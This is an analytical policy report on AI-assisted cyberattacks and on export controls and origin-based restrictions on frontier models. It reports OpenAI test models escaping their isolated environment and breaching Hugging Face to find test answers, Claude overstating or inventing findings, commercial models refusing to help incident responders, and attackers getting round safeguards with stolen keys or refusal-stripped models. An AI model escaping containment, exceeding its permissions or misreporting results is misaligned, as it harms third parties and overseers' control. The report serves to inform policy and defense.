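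Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. A person couldn't work that fast, so software must have done most of the work, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the percentage.

Two examples in the report allow a rough check of Anthropic's estimate. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In one theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People therefore supplied 1% to 14% of the working time, which is broadly consistent with the estimate. However, the examples leave out the time people spent choosing targets and building the software. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports a similar doubt from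 outside researchers, who pointed out that the supposedly autonomous campaign still took significant human work.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

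The evidence that the hackers used Claude is strong, because Anthropic could see the activity on its own service, but the evidence that they worked for the Chinese state is weaker. Anthropic names no victims, doesn't explain the attribution and gives no technical details that other investigators could check. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), more cautiously calls this a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The company also had mixed interests in publishing, since the case was embarrassing but advertised what Claude could do.

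Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the group used, but the campaign took place before Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. By June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated company network. A similar group could now run a model of roughly that ability on its own computers, where no developer could monitor its use.

### OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face breach

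In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype it never intended to release. It had switched off the models' usual safeguards and was using ExploitGym, the attack-development test that Z.ai later ran on GLM-5.3.

The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have the test answers. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

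OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Its later technical report gives most of these dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | AI agents in training started leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from an ExploitGym test, and staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the server's software and shut it down |
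| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents used another unknown flaw in the same software to reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| July 19 | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to the breach and informed Hugging Face |
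| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally, as the company said in its first statement, but did so six days after the breach ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

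The Hugging Face breach was an accident in which models pursued a goal by means their developer hadn't intended, rather than ordinary human misuse. OpenAI's staff asked the models to write exploits, but only for a test, and nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. The breach is good evidence that American models could break into a real company in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how often people use them to do so.

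### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

American models attacked Hugging Face, an American company, so only the defense crossed a border, by using a Chinese model. Hugging Face first asked commercial frontier models to analyze logs of more than 17,000 actions, but they refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face didn't name those models, but The Stack identifies them as American and quotes the company's complaint that their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

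The reason is probably that attack logs contain the attacker's commands, and a filter that looks for such commands will find them whether a hacker or an investigator submits the text.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This also meant that it didn't have to send its security logs to another company.

Accounts differ on how much GLM-5.2 did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says it helped detect the breach and respond to it. SC Media's more detailed *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* says that Hugging Face's own AI-based alert system detected the intrusion and AI agents analyzed it afterward. GLM-5.2 therefore probably helped mainly with the analysis.

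The American models never attempted this work, so the episode doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at it. A suitable American open-weight model might have done just as well. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders more help from its models. Closed-model developers can partly solve the problem by vetting customers in this way, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

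This is the best-documented of the three incidents, because both OpenAI, which developed the attacking models, and Hugging Face, the victim, published accounts. OpenAI was slower to give details. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its technical report later, after the security company CrowdStrike had helped check its main findings. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, for an independent assessment of the models' behavior.

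### The attack on Taiwan's government

On August 12, 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had broken into the systems of an unnamed Asian government. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026).

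Dream had found an online archive of almost 1,400 files from the operation. The files described an attack that lasted from July 1 to July 4, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* (2026). Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN story, reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records. Up to eight agents worked at once. They ranked possible ways in and looked online for other techniques when one failed.

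The operation also targeted a nuclear safety agency, government technology suppliers and at least seven energy companies. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the agents scanned them for weaknesses, though some reports give the impression that the hackers broke into all of them.

#### Which models did the hackers use?

Nobody has publicly identified the models. Reports name Hermes and OpenClaw, but these are agent frameworks, which let a language model use tools, store information and divide up work. The user has to connect a model to them.

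TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) says the attack used eight open-source models. These were probably eight agents rather than eight models, since one model can run all eight agents. In the same article, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck refers to eight agents and notes that Dream's report doesn't identify the model.

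CyberScoop also describes the models as open-source. If that is right, a Chinese model is a plausible guess, because the strongest open-weight models at the time were Chinese and GLM-5.2 had come out about two weeks earlier. But a framework can also connect to a closed model through its developer's service. Dream says the hackers had to get around safeguards, but both open-weight and closed models have those. The models' country of origin is therefore unknown, so the incident can't count as misuse of a Chinese model.

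#### How much did the AI do alone?

CNN called the attack "fully autonomous", Dream's report called it "near-autonomous", and Taiwan's ministry called it a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents. The ministry's description seems the safest, because the ministry had investigated the affected systems, while Dream was working mainly from the hackers' files. Dream also says that people have to adjust a system like this carefully.

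The agents didn't need exceptional hacking skill. According to Hogue-Spears, every confirmed entry point relied on familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords and faulty login checks. The agents also searched for unknown flaws but found none that worked on the government's live systems. The AI added speed and the ability to follow many leads at once. Open-weight models were some months behind at writing exploits, but that would matter little for an attack like this.

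#### Who was behind it?

The hackers' notes were in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China. Some of the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, but only because the victim, Taiwan's government, uses that script. Hogue-Spears concludes that the evidence points to an operator who uses mainland Chinese and has targets that would interest Beijing, but doesn't establish that the Chinese state directed the attack. Taiwan's statement didn't mention China, according to Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

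The ministry's confirmation is good evidence that an AI-assisted attack took place. The numbers of accounts and records come from Dream, which sells cybersecurity and so benefits from attention to such attacks. Hogue-Spears found that Dream's report gives no technical indicators that other defenders could search for, and that it contradicts itself on whether the hackers installed backdoors. The figures may well be right, but outsiders can't check them.

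### Which models do other attackers use?

Threat reports from the second half of 2026 describe attackers using both American and Chinese models. Anthropic covers misuse of Claude that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including these hacking operations:

- **A group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha.** At least two were undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organizations around the world and used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. Its hands-on intrusions were mainly against victims in China, so an American model was helping people in China attack Chinese organizations.
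- **A Russian espionage group.** It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it went unnoticed.
- **A French-speaking activist.** This person targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organizations in Europe and got into at least 14. The activist used Claude through access keys stolen from paying customers, which made the activity look like theirs.

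These attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It credits those models' safeguards, but attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks without further instructions. The attacker ran DeepSeek through Hermes, one of the frameworks from the Taiwan attack. The attacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and made only limited use of Western tools. The successful break-ins still came from manual work.

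The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports that Chinese hackers more than doubled their attacks by using DeepSeek. The entry is an AI-written summary of a news article that also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence for how much attacks increased or how much of the increase was due to DeepSeek.

Chinese models sometimes refuse to help attackers. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, a report from November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. The victims included universities and emergency service providers. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. Chinese open-source models also refused, and even responded with lectures about the law. The operator ended up using models with their refusals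 removed, which ran on local hardware, were less capable and made many mistakes.

The operator's wording may have made the purpose obvious, since GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests. The refusals left the operator with worse tools but didn't stop the attacks.

### What three cases can't show about frequency

| Incident | Model and country of origin | User | Target |
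|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, United States | Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | About 30 organizations in several countries |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an OpenAI prototype, United States | OpenAI, which was running a test and didn't intend the attack | Hugging Face, United States |
| Hugging Face investigation, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, China | Hugging Face, United States | Logs of the attack |
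| Attack on Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Hackers overseas, probably Chinese speakers | Taiwan's government |

These cases show that such combinations occur, but not how common they are. They stand out because they were unusual and crossed borders in some way. Anthropic likewise says it chose its own examples because they were notable, not because they were typical.

Counts of AI misuse are scarce, and none of the threat reports counts attacks across different companies' models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to create offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But these figures cover only Claude, and one attacker can have many accounts.

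Adding up the published cases wouldn't solve the problem, because some attacks are much easier to discover than others. Anthropic can look for misuse on its own service, but nobody can monitor a model running on an attacker's computer. Those cases tend to come to light when the attacker is careless, as with the archive that Dream found.

Suppose hackers carried out 100 attacks with closed American models and 300 with open-weight Chinese ones. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second became public, people would hear about ten attacks with American models and three with Chinese ones. American models would account for 77% of the known cases but only 25% of the actual attacks. The real detection rates are unknown, so this bias can't be corrected and could be larger or smaller than in the example.

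Investigators could instead start from a random sample of victims and try to work out which model, if any, attacked each one. Hugging Face's experience suggests this would often fail. The company had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and still didn't know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward.

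## The June 2026 US order on foreign access to Claude Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let foreigners use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

### What the government ordered

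Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Fable 5, which blocked most hacking requests, was for the general public. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, was only for a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the central passage, which required Anthropic to get a license before sending the models to any other country or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and companies incorporated abroad. The order therefore restricted access for a hospital in Toronto, a French engineer on a work visa in New York and many of Anthropic's own researchers.

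Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The letter gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards.

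Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had found the method. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

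The technical evidence favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made a similar point in an interview with Hendrix (*Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, 2026). He said Amazon had not got Fable 5 to search a huge program for hours and then write complete attacks, the ability that sets Mythos apart.

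### How the order ended

| Date | What happened | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | selected Glasswing partners | the public |
| June 12 | Commerce imposed the license requirement | no customers | no customers |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" | approved US organizations | no customers |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the requirement | approved US organizations, with others under discussion | the public, from July 1 |

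The June 26 letter also exempted the foreign employees of the approved organizations and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). After two weeks, Commerce was therefore restricting access for those organizations by employer instead of nationality.

In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

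Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. An attacker can still try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and making that many attempts might also attract attention. The new filter also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests than the old one did.

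The government continued to control access, but less formally. OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the administration's request. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which organizations got new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

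### Is using a hosted model an export?

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The government normally changes the rules in public, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and in private. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

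Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The main legal difficulty is that a Fable user never receives the model, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover such access.

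The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, because enough of a model's answers can transfer some of its abilities to another model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software, where giving a foreigner in the United States the version customers run isn't a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But that would justify controlling those answers, not every conversation a foreigner has with the model.

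It is also hard to see why a rule about military intelligence in China and Russia should apply to a Canadian law firm. The best defense is that a ban limited to a few countries would have been easy to avoid. A spy wouldn't open an account under a Chinese military address, and resellers had already given Chinese labs access to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A worldwide ban on foreigners is harder to avoid, but a spy can still use an American front company.

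Four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process in the 2018 law and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

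### What nationality checks can stop

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic runs the models on servers it controls. A company that hosts its model can require an account and a payment card, see roughly where a request comes from, and ask for a passport. It can also keep records, and Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

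A developer can't enforce such an order on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after Lutnick's letter. If the Chinese government had sent Z.ai a similar order a week later, the company could have closed its own service and taken down the model file, but it couldn't have identified the people who already had copies or checked their nationality.

Even for a hosted model, nationality is difficult to check. An internet address shows a person's apparent location, but not their citizenship. A company would have to collect identity documents from every user, including the employees of its business customers. That would stop foreign users who are unwilling to lie and make bulk access slower and more expensive for the rest. The hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 would have needed false or stolen identities.

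Three kinds of misuse would remain:

- **Misuse by Americans.** A citizen who wants to break into a hospital passes the check.
- **Misuse through other people's accounts.** The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's threat report used access keys stolen from paying customers, so the company would have seen the customers' nationality.
- **Misuse of another model.** A foreigner who can't use Fable 5 can download a Chinese model. For the behavior in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7 would have been good enough.

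Nationality is a poor filter for attackers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a service has 400,000 American users and 600,000 foreign ones, including 20 American and 80 foreign would-be attackers. Half of the foreign attackers can steal or borrow an American's account. A perfect check of each account holder's nationality would stop 40 of the 100 attackers. It would also shut out almost 600,000 harmless people, about 15,000 for each attacker stopped. Some of those 40 attackers would switch to a model they can download.

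Limits on what people do with a model avoid some of these problems. On December 8, Anthropic announced that it would no longer let any customer use Claude to research ways to defeat encryption, as Martin reported. Such a rule also applies to Americans and to anyone using a stolen account. However, researchers who test encryption to improve it lose the tool too.

### What the delay was worth

The benefit of withholding Fable 5 depends on which danger the government wanted to prevent. If the danger was the bypass Amazon had found, withholding the model had almost no benefit, because weaker models could already do what the bypass allowed.

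The government may instead have feared that someone would soon find a broader bypass and gain Mythos 5's full ability to write exploits. Attackers couldn't get that ability elsewhere in June. GLM-5.3 came close to the older Mythos Preview in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks in October. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed badly, a lasting order could have delayed foreign attackers by roughly two to four and a half months. Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios, so even on that timeline the delay would have been temporary.

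But the safeguards hadn't failed badly. Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them before the launch, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. Mythos 5, which lacked the same protection, was available only to vetted partners. The order therefore took Mythos 5 away from defenders and the restricted model away from everyone else, while few attackers, if any, had access to the full capability.

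AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "advance notice". An example shows how much that notice helps a defender with and without access to the model. Suppose a hospital group's own software has 100 serious flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, attackers will have such a model in five months, and the group can fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month while it has access.

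| The group's access to the model | Flaws left when attackers catch up |
|---|---|
| All five months | 33 |
| All but 18 days | 37 |
| None | 100 |

On these assumptions, an 18-day interruption does modest harm. If the restriction lasted the full five months, this hospital group would gain nothing from the delay, because every flaw would still be there when the attackers arrived.

Real defenders would gain less from access than the table suggests. Stamos says Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, spent about a million dollars searching its own code with Mythos. Few hospitals could afford that, and someone still has to check and install each fix. Defenders without access also benefit when others find flaws in shared software. If an American company fixes a flaw in the Linux kernel, hospitals in Toronto can install the same update. But nobody in the United States is likely to examine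 software that only one Canadian hospital group uses.

The strongest justification for the order is that it was a precaution that caused little disruption. Officials had heard an alarming report from a company that knew the model well, and few customers depended on Fable 5 because it had been public for only three days. The order may also have pushed Anthropic to make the new filter sooner. But none of this required treating foreigners differently from Americans. A short pause for all users, with written conditions for ending it, would have addressed the same concern more directly. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent legal process. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Washington used a blunt remedy because it had no trusted way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate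 remedy.

### Defenders and allies abroad

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter, organized by Stamos, asking the government to lift the restrictions. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." These people sell or use security tools and had an interest in keeping access, but the imbalance they describe is real, because a criminal with a stolen account can ignore an export order that a hospital obeys.

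Foreign defenders probably lost less than some reactions implied. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models, so those institutions should have been able to keep using Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker at hacking. But they were shut out of the newest model for longer than Americans were. When the order ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 access for its international partners.

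The order also covered the staff of Britain's AISI, who had just helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Taken literally, it would have required AISI, one of the few bodies able to judge the new filter, to get a license before trying it.

The order's political effects may outlast its practical ones. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders calling for European control over AI. Officials in allied countries had learned that Washington could cut them off on a Friday evening without warning. Stamos expects companies, especially outside the United States, to keep an open-weight model as a backup. The order was intended to keep American AI from China, but it gave American allies a reason to use Chinese AI because the strongest open-weight models in June 2026 were Chinese.

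### What Washington has considered for Chinese open-weight models

The government has been much more hesitant about models that anyone can download. In 2025, Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials discussed alternatives to a ban, including limits on government purchases and public warnings about security, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which follows an Axios report. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies could face sanctions if they had stolen American technology through distillation.

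Technology companies campaigned against restrictions, and by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November, the government tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips but did not restrict their models.

The newest proposal is milder. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from November 18, reports that officials were considering a rule requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairmen are separately investigating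 American companies that use Chinese models. Officials had still not punished any Chinese AI company for distillation.

Supporters of restrictions worry mainly about dependence. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, and officials fear that American companies will become unable to do without Chinese models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own servers. Restrictions could also reduce what Chinese labs gain from distilling American models.

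Opponents reply that the models are cheap and useful, including for defense, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered. They also doubt that limits on open models would slow China. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

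The case for restricting Americans' use of Chinese models to prevent misuse is weak. A disclosure rule would inform the public about Airbnb's chatbot, but hackers wouldn't comply with it. A complete ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using the models, but criminals at home and abroad would still have the files. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Adding Moonshot to the list would mainly limit what Americans could supply to the company, and existing copies of its models would remain in circulation.

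Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at points where someone has a choice to make. The most important choice is whether to publish a model's weights, but Chinese companies and their government make that decision for Chinese models. Washington could require a license before an American company publishes dangerous weights. Vagle (2026) warns in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that courts might treat weights as protected speech, and argues that any licensing system should include safeguards for such speech.

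Hosting is the other point of control. Few people can run the largest Chinese models at home, so many users rent access from a cloud company, which can monitor them much as Anthropic monitors Claude's users. American hosts could watch for attacks without banning the models. A well-funded group could buy its own servers or find a less careful host abroad, but an amateur would have fewer options.

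## Does a model's country of origin change its risk?

The June 2026 order sorted users by nationality. Many proposals for Chinese open-weight models sort models by nationality instead, which makes sense only if a Chinese model is more dangerous than an equally capable American one. The opposing view is that the danger depends on who uses a model and for what. Applied to misuse, the argument has three steps:

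1. How much harm someone can do with a model depends on its ability, the person's access to it, its safeguards, the person's intentions and the target's defenses.
2. The developer's country doesn't fix any of these.
3. Two models with the same ability, access and safeguards therefore carry the same risk of misuse when the same person uses them against the same target.

Written as probabilities, the conclusion is

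P(harm | ability, access, safeguards, intentions, defenses, country) = P(harm | ability, access, safeguards, intentions, defenses)

The bar means "given". Someone who already knows the first five things learns nothing more about the risk from the developer's country.

The average Chinese model could still be less safe than the average American one if more of the Chinese models are open-weight. Suppose that open-weight models fail to stop 80% of would-be attackers and closed models fail to stop 10%, regardless of country. If nine of the ten leading Chinese models are open and only two of the ten leading American ones are, the average failure rate is 73% for the Chinese models and 24% for the American ones. An official comparing a Chinese model with an American one would be right to worry more about the Chinese model if they knew only the countries, but would have no reason to if they also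 knew that both models were open.

People in both countries have made parts of the argument that a model's risk depends on its abilities, not its country of origin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested that all powerful models should undergo safety tests, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That rule would apply regardless of nationality, although Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls on China. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) on the spread of Chinese models describes the first problem as "not about China, but about AI as a technology", because the supply chain for AI software is so hard to audit.

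China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September about AI in the hands of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives", according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). He named Claude and GPT among the models that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. His warning supports the claim that AI models can help attackers, but he didn't say that a Chinese model would be just as dangerous in the same hands. Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Each official singled out the other country's models, although attackers use models from both countries.

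### The case in *Red Lines*

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) makes the most detailed case that origin matters. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepts that some risks come with any capable model that has poor safeguards, but argues that the most significant ones come from China's political system, in which the Communist Party can direct any company.

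The report sorts the risks into six categories. The answers in the last column of the table are not Remler's.

| Category | The risk Remler describes | Would the risk remain if the same model were American? |
|---|---|---|
| Military modernization | The Chinese military uses AI for planning, command and hacking | Partly. It could download open weights but couldn't get unreleased models |
| Proxy empowerment | Other states and private groups gain dangerous abilities from open weights with weak safeguards | Yes |
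| Information control | The Party uses AI for censorship, surveillance and influence campaigns | Partly. Any open-weight model can sort posts or write propaganda |
| Systemic presence | Models in use abroad spread the Party's views and help Chinese intelligence collect data | Mostly not |
| Industrial dominance | AI makes Chinese industry more competitive | Mostly, if Chinese companies could download the model |
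| Economic leverage | Countries that build on Chinese models come to depend on China | No. They would depend on the United States instead |

Private misuse falls under proxy empowerment, which Remler blames on open weights and weak safeguards. An American model can also have these, so the report does little to challenge the argument about private misuse. Its case is much stronger for espionage and dependence.

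Some of Remler's evidence is weaker than it looks. Remler writes that DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude Opus 4.5's technical abilities while refusing far fewer harmful hacking requests, but the report's chart of hacking scores shows Opus 4.5 well above R1. Remler also claims that Chinese developers have done nothing about biological risks, shortly after noting that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biology questions. The report criticizes Britain's AISI for never having mentioned a Chinese model, but AISI first did so in July.

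Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates the report into Chinese and replies to it in an introduction. The writer calls the report a product of confrontational thinking that serves to lobby for suppressing China. The writer adds that the United States has long used its control of software, payments and satellite navigation as a weapon, for example by restricting Russia's access to American software after the invasion of Ukraine, and presents Chinese models as a way to break that monopoly. The writer thus agrees with Remler that origin matters because dependence on a foreign power's technology is dangerous, but is worried about dependence on the United States.

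### Release policy and safeguards

The second step of the argument is true as stated, because there are exceptions in both countries. In the US, Amazon and Reflection AI have published model weights, and in China, Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max private. But a developer's country is still a good indicator of how it is likely to release a model and how well it will protect the model.

Safeguards differ between the countries even among open-weight models. In Reflection AI's biology tests, three American open-weight models refused most of the dangerous requests, and no Chinese model did. According to Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026), a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with crimes such as hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while similar American models refused almost every request.

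However, the differences within China can be even larger. Remler reports how often successive models from three Chinese companies refused harmful biology questions:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 98% | 6% |
| ByteDance | 96% | 7% |
| MiniMax | 34% | under 1% |

The refusal rates fell sharply when the companies switched to reasoning models and recovered after public benchmarks exposed the problem. The developers' country was the same throughout, so it can't explain changes of about 90 points. The changes more likely depended on how much each company focused on safety at the time. Remler suspects the companies patched their models only to improve their published scores. Even so, the recovery suggests that outside testing can change how Chinese developers behave.

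Differences in refusals between Chinese and US models hardly matter for skilled attackers, who can fine-tune any open-weight model to remove its refusals. The differences matter more for amateurs, who use models without modifying them.

### Censorship, data collection and hidden behavior

A model's country of origin can also affect its answers directly. Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that subverts state power. To measure the effect, CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%, Kimi K2 Thinking about 25%, and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models about 14%. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the bias is in the weights and remains wherever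 someone runs them.

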